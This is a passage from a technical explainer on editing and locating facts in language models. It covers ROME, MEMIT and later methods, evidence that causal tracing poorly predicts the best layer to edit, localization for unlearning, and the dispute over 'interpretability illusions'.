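| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The output for the common key now moves by only 9% of the gap instead of 60%. However, the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the first edit didn't change, now changes considerably. In a real model, *C* is computed from all kinds of Wikipedia text, so the edit may do little to preserve the output for an obscure subject that resembles the edited one.

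### One key for every question about a subject

GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its key at "le" is the same whatever text follows, and the edited layer returns *v*\* every time. That one vector has to supply both the new city and everything else about the tower that later layers need from this MLP layer.

The second term of the search protects only the subject's general type, and it can fail to do even that. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft instead of Sega as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*. In one text, the edited model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

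*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) divides an edit of this kind into an address, which determines which inputs receive the change, and a write, which determines the change itself. In ROME, the address is *C*⁻¹*k*\* and the write is Λ. ROME calculates the address without any examples of questions that the edit should not affect. In tests by Li and colleagues, a model's raw activations matched a reworded request to the right edit among others about the same subject 31% of the time, compared with 86% for an address trained on such examples.

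They also built an editor that uses trained addresses in a single MLP layer. Across three models and three benchmarks, the addresses were narrow enough that at least 98% of answers to questions outside the edits stayed the same. But the edited models gave the new answer to only 22% to 47% of reworded questions, because most rewordings failed to activate the address.

### Results on zsRE and CounterFact

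zsRE is a question-answering benchmark with true facts. On 10,000 of its records, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the wanted answer to 22.2% of questions before editing and 99.8% after a ROME edit. For paraphrases, the figure rose from 21.3% to 88.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% and 82.1%. The best result on paraphrases, 99.3%, came from MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict weight changes, in a version trained on zsRE itself. ROME was competitive here, but these results alone don't set it apart.

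CounterFact is a harder test because its edits insert false facts and it includes prompts about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 of its records on GPT-2 XL, making one edit at a time. The percentages are the share of prompts for which the model gives the wanted answer a higher probability than the competing one.

| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
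| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning could make the new fact generalise to paraphrases or leave facts about similar subjects mostly unchanged, but not both. ROME did both, losing less than three percentage points of specificity. In GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% on efficacy, 99.1% on generalisation and 78.9% on specificity, compared with a specificity of 83.0% before editing.

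The knowledge-neuron edit hardly changed the answers. Dai and colleagues had developed it for BERT, and Meng and colleagues used another group's GPT-2 version with its default settings, so better tuning might have helped. Even so, the contrast fits the view that a fact is a pattern over many neurons better than the view that it is stored in a few.

ROME's edits generalize almost perfectly to paraphrases, but their effect is weaker there. After an edit, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 points on paraphrases.

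The text that edited models generate is in some ways better evidence than their scores. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, it placed Loch Lomond nearby. Neither edit mentioned these places, so the model must have combined the new fact with others it already had, rather than just memorizing a sentence. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

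### From editing back to storage

Meng and colleagues repeated ROME edits at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and averaged the scores over facts. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, damaged other facts, or both. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest MLP effect. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

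Tracing had also identified the late attention layers at the end of the prompt, so they tried an edit there. They fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33 to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model then completed the original prompt with "Rome", but elsewhere still called the tower a symbol of France. This fits the idea that MLP layers recall the fact and later attention layers only pass on the answer. However, this edit differed from the MLP edit in method as well as location, so location may not fully explain the different results.

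The agreement between tracing and editing supports the hypothesis, because the edits could have worked best elsewhere. But the same pattern could appear even if the middle layers didn't store the original facts. At the token "Space", the model can't yet distinguish the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle, so an edit there would affect both. After the name, the hidden states depend on the wording of the question, so a key from one prompt may not match the key from a paraphrase. Editing at the last subject token avoids both problems, wherever the fact is stored.

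A similar argument applies to depth. In the lowest layers, the model may not yet have combined the tokens of the subject's name, and in the highest layers, attention heads may already have copied the relevant information from the subject. An edit between these two stages is most likely to both identify the subject and affect the answer.

Park and Jo found a pattern consistent with this when they edited masked diffusion models. The last subject token was again the best place to edit, but the first also worked well, and success dropped sharply at tokens after the subject. In these models, the hidden state at "Space" can already include information from "Needle". Edits worked across a broad range of layers, and the best range overlapped but did not exactly match the site found by causal tracing.

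The best layer also depends on the editing method. When Meng and colleagues used 50 records to choose a layer for ordinary fine-tuning, they chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. When they limited how much the weights could change, they chose layer 0 in both models. The original facts were in the same weights throughout, so these differences must come from how the methods work. We also can't tell from averages over facts whether tracing can identify the best layer for any one fact. Nor can we tell from high scores whether an edit erases the old fact or only outweighs it.

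### Many facts across several layers

ROME wasn't meant for large numbers of edits. In GPT-J, it worked well for up to ten successive edits but was deteriorating by 32. After 10,000, its edit success, generalization and specificity were all about 50%, no better than choosing randomly between the old and new answers.

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues developed for this purpose, writes many facts at once and spreads each one over several MLP layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, which they chose with causal tracing. For each fact, it first searches for a change to the hidden state after layer 8 that produces the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of that change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest, so that each layer contributes about equally. After each layer's edit, MEMIT recalculates the keys and the remaining gap, because changing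 one layer alters the inputs to the next. Within a layer, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where *K*₁ contains the new keys, *R* contains the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, and *C*₀ is the estimate of *C* multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old associations.

Unlike ROME, this formula doesn't force an exact match. In the two-neuron example with *C*₀ the identity, it would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). This tolerance lets thousands of facts share a matrix. After 10,000 simultaneous edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for edit success, 88.6% for generalization and 73.7% for specificity. Meng and colleagues divided the change equally among layers because smaller weight changes had proved more robust in earlier work, so the equal division isn't evidence about how facts are stored.

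Most later methods of this type, called locate-then-edit methods, change how the update is calculated but not where it is applied. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update to directions that have almost no effect on a large sample of existing keys. It reports 98.9% edit success after 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. It edits the same layers as MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

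Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all follow from one formula, with different weights on making the new facts exact and protecting the old ones. Their own version gives the same result whether edits are made one by one or together, provided that each layer's targets stay fixed. After 10,000 successive edits in Qwen3-8B, edit success was 91.3%, but generalization was 49.0% and the score for leaving other answers unchanged was 8.8%. They too edit the second MLP matrix with keys from the last subject token, in layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL (ROME edits layer 18), 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and 4 to 8 of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

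Some researchers run causal tracing again for each new model. *Moir* (2026) selects the run of adjacent layers with the highest total effect, which is layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of freezing the MLP layers and freezing the attention layers differed most. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that the effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, but in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances, so its method edits the two groups of layers separately.

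These methods still assume that layers with a strong tracing effect are good places to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) drops this assumption and uses gradients to choose the layers.

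## Does causal tracing predict which layer is best to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing both pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but they compared averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where its own tracing effect is large. Hase and colleagues tested this one fact at a time and found almost no relationship between a layer's tracing effect and how well editing that layer worked.

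### How averages can mislead

The invented figures below show how tracing and editing results can agree on average but not for individual facts. They give the tracing effect and edit score, each from 0 to 1, for four facts at two layers.

| Fact | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit score, layer 6 | Edit score, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
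| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In the bottom row, the layer with the larger tracing effect, layer 6, also has the better edit score. This isn't true for facts C and D, whose tracing effect is larger at layer 20 but whose edits work better at layer 6. A fact's tracing effect at a given layer doesn't help predict its edit score there either. At layer 6, the two facts with an effect of 0.8 score 0.95 and 0.85, and so do the two with an effect of 0.2.

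A regression measures this with R², the share of the variation in edit scores that a predictor accounts for. In the table, the choice of layer alone accounts for 80% of the variation and the tracing effect alone for about 11%. Both together still account for 80%, because the tracing effect's 11% comes entirely from the difference between the two layers' averages, which the choice of layer already captures.

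### The experiment on GPT-J

Hase and colleagues kept the 652 facts from a tenth of CounterFact that GPT-J knew, meaning that the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens it generated. For each fact, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time and measured the largest effect across the prompt's tokens, as a fraction of the total damage from the noise.

They then used ROME to insert each record's false answer, in separate edits at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 (the last). Their main measure of edit success is the rewrite score:

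$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *P* is the probability of the new answer before or after the edit.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet edits within MEMIT's range could still change these facts. The positions of the peaks depend partly on how many layers the experimenters restore together. A ten-layer window centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, but one centred on layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5 because it is cut off at the edge of the model. This favours layer 5, and narrower windows shift the peaks towards the two ends of the model.

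At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation would be clearly positive if tracing were a useful guide to editing. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing to the choice of layer.

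### Edits that resemble tracing

One possible reason for the mismatch is that inserting a false answer is a different task from causal tracing, which starts from a noised subject and measures the return of the true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the original task might be to make GPT-J answer "Sweden". The others were:

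- Tracing reversal: make the model give the answer that it gives when the subject is noisy.
- Erasure: lower the probability of "Spain".
- Amplification: raise the probability of "Spain" further.
- Forcing: raise the probability of "Spain" for a prompt with a noisy subject.

Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing. For erasure, the researchers used only the 489 facts whose right answer had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to erase.

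They also used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how much the weights could change. The five-layer methods could edit exactly the layers that a tracing window had restored. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained, and the largest additional share that tracing explained with any method.

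| Task | Layer alone, range over four methods | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false answer | 68–95% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 7–75% | 1.5 |
| Erasure | 64–93% | 0.3 |
| Amplification | 38–91% | 1.1 |
| Forcing | 35–70% | 3.2 |

The result for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should matter most when removing it. Tracing hardly helped with amplification either, even though amplification also acts directly on the stored fact.

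Tracing predicted edit success best in the forcing task with fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned five layers, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success, tracing alone explained 10.0%, and the two together explained 66.6%. Tracing therefore added 3.2 points, about 9% of the variation that layer choice left unexplained, so the relationship is real but weak. Choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than following the tracing results. Hase and colleagues attribute tracing's better predictions in this task to the noisy input, because changing only the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, had made little difference in the other tasks.

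### Robustness checks

Hase and colleagues got the same main result when they varied the experiment. On zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, the choice of edit layer explained 79.5% of the variation in ROME's rewrite scores, and tracing effects explained 4.2%. In GPT-2 XL, where they edited 14 layers and repeated two of the tasks, tracing added at most about two percentage points to the variation explained. Restoring ten layers at a time instead of five gave nearly identical results. When they measured the tracing effect at the last subject token, the position that ROME edits, it did not correlate positively with rewrite scores at any layer. When they used Meng and colleagues' original measures, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.

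They also tried a different test in place of causal tracing. They set the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers to zero at the subject's tokens and measured how much of the right answer's probability was lost. This didn't predict edit success either, so the mismatch isn't specific to adding noise and restoring clean activations.

Another possibility is that most facts are spread so widely that an edit to almost any layer reaches part of them. The researchers tested this on 74 facts with concentrated tracing effects, meaning that no more than three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large. For these facts, the choice of layer to edit explained 92.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 92.9%.

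### Is there anything left for tracing to predict?

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score mostly because ROME fails at the last layer, layer 28. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the others except layer 28. For the choice of layer to explain so much variation, the average at layer 28 must have been close to zero, as the published regression errors also imply. ROME would fail there wherever facts are stored, because it changes the MLP output at the subject's last token, and no attention layer follows layer 28 to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

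Nearly every edit worked at the other eight layers, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 also reflects only small variations around an average of 99%, so it doesn't show that a strong tracing effect makes a fact harder to edit.

Scores with more room to vary provide a better test. Hase and colleagues measured generalization with a paraphrase score, which applies the rewrite formula to reworded prompts, and specificity with a neighbourhood score:

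$$\text{neighbourhood score} = 1 - \frac{|P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |P_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

Here *P* is the new answer's probability for a similar subject. The denominator is the largest possible change, so 1 means that the edit did not change *P*. The table gives the results for inserting a false answer.

| Score | ROME: layer alone | ROME: tracing adds (points) | Fine-tuning one layer: layer alone | Fine-tuning one layer: tracing adds (points) |
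|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 0.1 | 75.6% | 0.2 |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 2.4 | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.2 |

These results answer much of the objection, because tracing predicted little even when the layer left much of the variation unexplained. The layer left about a quarter of the variation in fine-tuning's rewrite scores unexplained, and tracing accounted for less than 1% of that remainder. For ROME's paraphrase scores, 72% was unexplained, and tracing accounted for about 3% of it. The average of all three ROME scores had a slightly negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

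The same table only partly supports another of their conclusions, that the choice of layer matters far more than the tracing effect. The layer does matter far more for edit success and, for ROME, for generalization. But it explains only about 1% of the variation in specificity, so neither predicts specificity well.

The best layer also depends on which side effects matter. In another test, the unedited model wrote five short texts about each subject, each beginning with the subject's name and "is a". The researchers then measured how much an edit raised the model's perplexity on these texts. Edits to later layers generally raised it less, which is mostly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores.

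Two weaknesses in the design could still hide a relationship. First, tracing effects are noisy, and noise in a predictor lowers its correlation with the outcome. The layer where the effect peaks can move when the prompt is reworded, which led Benz and colleagues to doubt that tracing can locate a fact to within a single layer. This noise might make the null result less informative about storage, but it wouldn't make tracing a better guide to editing. Second, the regressions have no term for each fact. If some facts are hard to edit at every layer, those differences add variation that tracing was never meant to predict. Comparing layers within each fact would remove that variation.

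### What the result means for localization

Hase and colleagues tested only two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, using short English prompts about a limited set of relations. They warn that results may differ for larger models, other kinds of knowledge, and other methods of locating and editing facts.

Hase et al. still see value in causal tracing. In their view, it shows which hidden states carry a fact, and it helped reveal the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, where ROME also works best on average. But they note that showing that tracing predicts the best token to edit would require a fact-by-fact comparison, like the one they made for layers.

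Like Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness, Hase and colleagues' result undermines the common practice of confirming where a fact is stored by editing that location. If edits work almost equally well at layers with strong and weak tracing effects, a successful edit at a traced layer is only weak evidence that tracing found the right place. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers.

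Hase and colleagues also suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people decide how best to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues accept the findings on causal tracing but disagree with this broader conclusion. They traced grammatical agreement as well as facts and could not distinguish the two sites that Meng and colleagues had described, either for grammar or for many of the facts. They think the problem is that the understanding is incomplete and that ROME, which changes only an MLP layer, leaves out the role of attention. They expect that an account of the whole circuit would give better control.

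Their own tests of ROME confirmed that its edits work in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues had reported, and showed that an edit may not carry over to synonyms. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In tests of this kind on GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of the original prompts, but on far fewer of the reversed or synonymous ones. The paraphrases that Hase and colleagues used always keep the subject's exact wording, so their scores would not reflect the failures with synonyms.

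These failures show that ROME's control is limited, but Niu and colleagues do not demonstrate a better edit based on a whole circuit, so their results leave open whether a fuller understanding would improve that control. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because even Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help to improve editing eventually.

### Choosing a layer in newer models

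Despite these results, causal tracing is still commonly used, and Barez and colleagues describe localization as a standard first step in knowledge editing. The best alternative so far is to test edits at many layers on a small set of facts and use the layer that works best on average.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* compared editing every fact at the same layer with editing each fact at its own best layer. It used a corrected version of ROME on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. On CounterFact, the best single layer gave 98.7%, 99.95% and 100% edit success respectively, and the best layer for each fact gave 100% in all three models. The per-fact results come from trying every layer and keeping the best result, so no method of locating facts could have improved on the best single layer by more than 1.3 percentage points.

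Choosing better layers helped more on WikiBio, which has longer texts. Using the best layer for each edit gave 89.0% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 82.6% for the best single layer and 68.9% for the layer that tracing selected. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 93.0%, 85.4% and 68.2%. Most of the loss from using tracing therefore came from choosing a poor layer for the whole dataset, not from using the same layer for every edit.

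The layers that were good to edit differed between models but were similar across datasets. The best layer found using 10% of a dataset usually worked about as well on the other 90%. This would be expected if the best layer to edit depends more on how a model processes information than on where it stores each fact.

Trying every layer is slow, so the same paper proposes a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis. For each layer *l*, it computes

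$$\text{score}(l) = \sum_{\text{facts}} g_l^{\text{old}} \cdot g_l^{\text{new}}$$

The vectors *g* are gradients, which measure how small changes to the layer's weights would affect the model's error on the old answer and on the new one. The score is high when the same changes affect both errors strongly and in the same direction. The method selects the layer with the highest total, without making any edits.

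Across most datasets and editing methods, this choice gave slightly better overall results than causal tracing. The average improvement in GPT-2 XL was about 2%. On WikiBio, it raised edit success in GPT-2 XL from 68.9% to 74.8%, still well below the 82.6% of the best single layer. Tracing did beat a random choice of layer, so it is of some use as a rough guide for a whole model. A poor choice of layer can make edits much less successful, especially at generalizing. On zsRE, random layers in GPT-2 XL gave 85.4% edit success and 59.2% on paraphrases, compared with 98.5% and 81.5% for the layer with the highest gradient score.

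Even the averages don't always agree. In the masked diffusion models that Park and Jo studied, the correlation between the tracing effect in a range of layers and the success of edits there was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Their two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream doesn't look like a flaw specific to tracing. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying edits directly.

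Other methods still choose layers separately for each fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) selects the MLP layer whose neurons respond most strongly to the input and edits it along with the layers on either side. This assumes that different facts are stored in different layers and that strong activity shows which layer stores a fact, but a layer can be very active without storing the fact.

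*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit in a version of Gemma3 that also processes images. Edit success was 94.8% in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen for each input. The paper favours choosing layers for each input, which also scored highest on a more detailed test of generalization, at 76.3% compared with 75.0% for tracing and 70.9% for the last three layers. But it scored lowest on the ordinary generalization test, about two points below tracing. The editor was a trained network, which may have learned to compensate for a poor choice of layer.

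### Does localization help to remove knowledge?

Removing knowledge, or unlearning, is a harder test of localization than rewriting it. An edit can make a new answer more likely than the old one without erasing the old one, which may still be recoverable with a different question or a little further training. Hase and colleagues' erasure task couldn't detect whether the old answer was still recoverable, because it measured only how far that answer's probability fell.

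Some results suggest that localization helps. *CLUE* (2025) compared methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Five methods that first select which parameters to change preserved the models' other abilities better than three that rely on ordinary fine-tuning. *CLUE* attributes this to localization sparing neurons irrelevant to the unwanted knowledge. But changing fewer parameters may do less damage wherever they are, so a fair test also needs a comparison with changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters.

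Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, included such a control. They argue that because causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, it may select those that extract an answer and put it into the required form, a step that many facts share. Changing those components could block a fact for one kind of question while leaving it available for another. In their view, it is better to edit the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's hidden state.

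They found these layers for 1,567 athletes and their sports by training simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states, then choosing the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLP layers that affect it through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to replace sets of 16 or 64 facts.

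Selecting components by their effect on the output often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. Fine-tuning only the lookup layers made the old answers harder to recover with multiple-choice questions. When Guo and colleagues retrained these models on half of the original facts, the other half also returned more slowly or not at all. This is good evidence that some ways of locating knowledge are useful for removing it. It is compatible with the fact-by-fact results in GPT-J, because Guo and colleagues located layers for groups of facts and judged the edits by more demanding tests.

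Localization can also be finer than a whole layer. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to a concept, such as biological toxins. It then finds those features in the values of MLP neurons and rewrites the values to suppress them. According to their survey, this brings a model's accuracy on the concept close to chance while preserving its general abilities. But such a concept covers many facts, so this result doesn't show that the same approach could isolate a single fact.

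How hard knowledge is to remove depends on how separate it is from other knowledge in the model's representations, as well as on its location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that kept different knowledge more separate better balanced forgetting the targeted knowledge with retaining the rest. So damage to other knowledge doesn't prove that a method edited the wrong place.

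None of these studies had an independent record of where the knowledge was. Checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by planting information in known weights. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups, which were in 15% of those weights, and preserve the details of the other three.

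The precision score is the probability that a random weight from the correct 15% shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight from outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one scores 1. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method scored 0.515 when removing email addresses, even though it suppressed the answers well. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915.

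They then fine-tuned the models on other people's details to see whether the removed ones would return. They asked for each of 100 email addresses up to 200 times, and counted an address as leaked if it appeared once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, another method based on localization, leaked many addresses. The method with access to the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses. But it did no better than the best existing method for phone numbers and driver's licences, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

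This supports the idea that knowing the right weights can make removal more lasting. Boglioni and colleagues also cite *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by Lee and colleagues (2025) as evidence that successful unlearning doesn't depend on targeting the parameters that current localization methods select. Both can be true if accurate localization would help but existing methods don't provide it.

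The experiment is less informative about causal tracing. Boglioni and colleagues did not run tracing on their models and, following earlier work, used AlphaEdit to edit early-to-middle layers. More importantly, they scattered each group's details at random across the eligible weights of nearly every layer, so no choice of layer could have separated the right weights from the wrong ones. A model that learns facts in ordinary training may concentrate them more in some layers than in others.

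## Why do edits succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be?

Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit facts at nine layers of GPT-J. The edits worked almost perfectly at eight of them, whether or not causal tracing had pointed to those layers. One possible reason is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, as Hase and colleagues suggest. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, an edit may work as well in a layer without the old fact as in one that has it.

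This explains how the new fact can fit, but not what happens to the old one. The old fact should still be in its original layer and should still raise the probability of the old answer, so an edit made elsewhere has to overcome that effect.

### Outweighing and cancelling

The residual stream adds up what every layer writes, so a later layer can overcome an earlier one in more than one way. Suppose layer 6 raises the score of "Seattle" by 5, no other layer affects the choice, and "Seattle" and "Paris" are the only possible answers. The table shows three edits that make the model answer "Paris".

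| Edit | Score for Seattle | Score for Paris | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Layer 6 adds 3 for Paris instead of 5 for Seattle | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Layer 9 adds 8 for Paris | 5 | 8 | 95% |
| Layer 9 subtracts 5 from Seattle and adds 3 for Paris | 0 | 3 | 95% |

Only the edit to layer 6 replaces the stored fact, but all three have the same effect on the answer. ROME's search accepts any vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", so it can find one that outweighs the old fact, cancels it or does some of both.

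If the old fact is in a layer above the edit, the model adds the new vector before it retrieves the old fact. The vector could change the subject's hidden state so that the higher layers no longer retrieve "Seattle", or it could be strong enough to outweigh what they add. ROME's search for the vector runs the rest of the model at every step, so it automatically accounts for those layers.

ROME can also change outputs that the model probably never stored as facts, such as which verb follows a particular phrase. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". When the sentence began with "The pilots", the edited model still used "are", so ROME had attached a new output to one phrase without changing the grammatical rule that normally determines the verb.

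### Directions that a layer does not normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains in more detail how an edit can work through a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. The explanation involves two kinds of direction, where a direction is a fixed combination of neurons. Activity along the first kind varies with the input but has no effect on the layer's output. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, at least 4,800 independent directions have no effect on the output, because the layer's second matrix turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600. Directions of the second kind are called dormant. Activity along them hardly varies between the relevant prompts but would change the answer if it did.

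A toy network with three neurons shows how the two kinds can combine. For an input *x*, the neurons have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the third neuron alone is responsible for this. The first neuron also carries the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant.

Now we give the network the input 1 and patch in activity from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The average of those neurons is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch raises both by 2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The third neuron, which normally determines the output, is still at 1. The patch changed the output by using the difference in the first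 neuron between the two runs to raise the second.

Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. They took pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer where patching would change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". These patches often worked, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. Patching all of the layer's neurons at once also made almost no difference, so in normal runs the layer had little effect on which city the model named.

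They then compared such interventions with ROME by calculating, for each edit in a set, the change in neuron activity along a single direction that would best imitate it. The match was close in layers 20 to 35, which start just above layer 18, where Meng and colleagues made their edits. The edits and their imitations had similar rewrite scores, responded to similar patterns of activity and disturbed the layer's other outputs by similar amounts. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the imitations' rewrite scores all fell below 0.001.

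Many layers probably receive enough information to identify the subject, and can influence the answer, without storing the fact. Makelov and colleagues conclude that ROME's success in a layer is not evidence that the fact is stored there. But they judged the imitation only by its rewrite score and the disturbance it caused, not by whether it changed related facts in the same way.

Researchers replaced the weights of an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small with random numbers and tested the model on a task of choosing between two names. They could still find a direction in which patching the activations strongly affected the answer. A layer with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't have stored whatever the patch seemed to reveal. This experiment patched activations and was not a ROME edit, but it shows that an intervention's success may depend little on what the layer has learned.

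### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call it an "interpretability illusion" to conclude from a successful patch of this kind that the model normally uses the direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that neuron activity naturally varies along directions that later weights ignore, so even a direction the model uses will often include some of this variation.

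Wu and colleagues' counterexample is the third neuron of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions would wrongly reject this neuron.

That result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and if you rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5 again. But the suspicious combination of the first two neurons leaves a remainder that points in the same direction, so it would also pass, and the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small. This supports Wu and colleagues' general doubt about the test, although their calculation does not.

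They also object to the experiment on facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to bring back the answer from the other prompt and probably wouldn't work for other facts. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as an explanation of how the model recalls locations. The objection matters less for editing, because ROME also fits its vector to one fact at a time.

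In the names task, the patch in the unmodified layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% but reversed its choice in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so reducing the preference by nearly half with one direction is a large effect.

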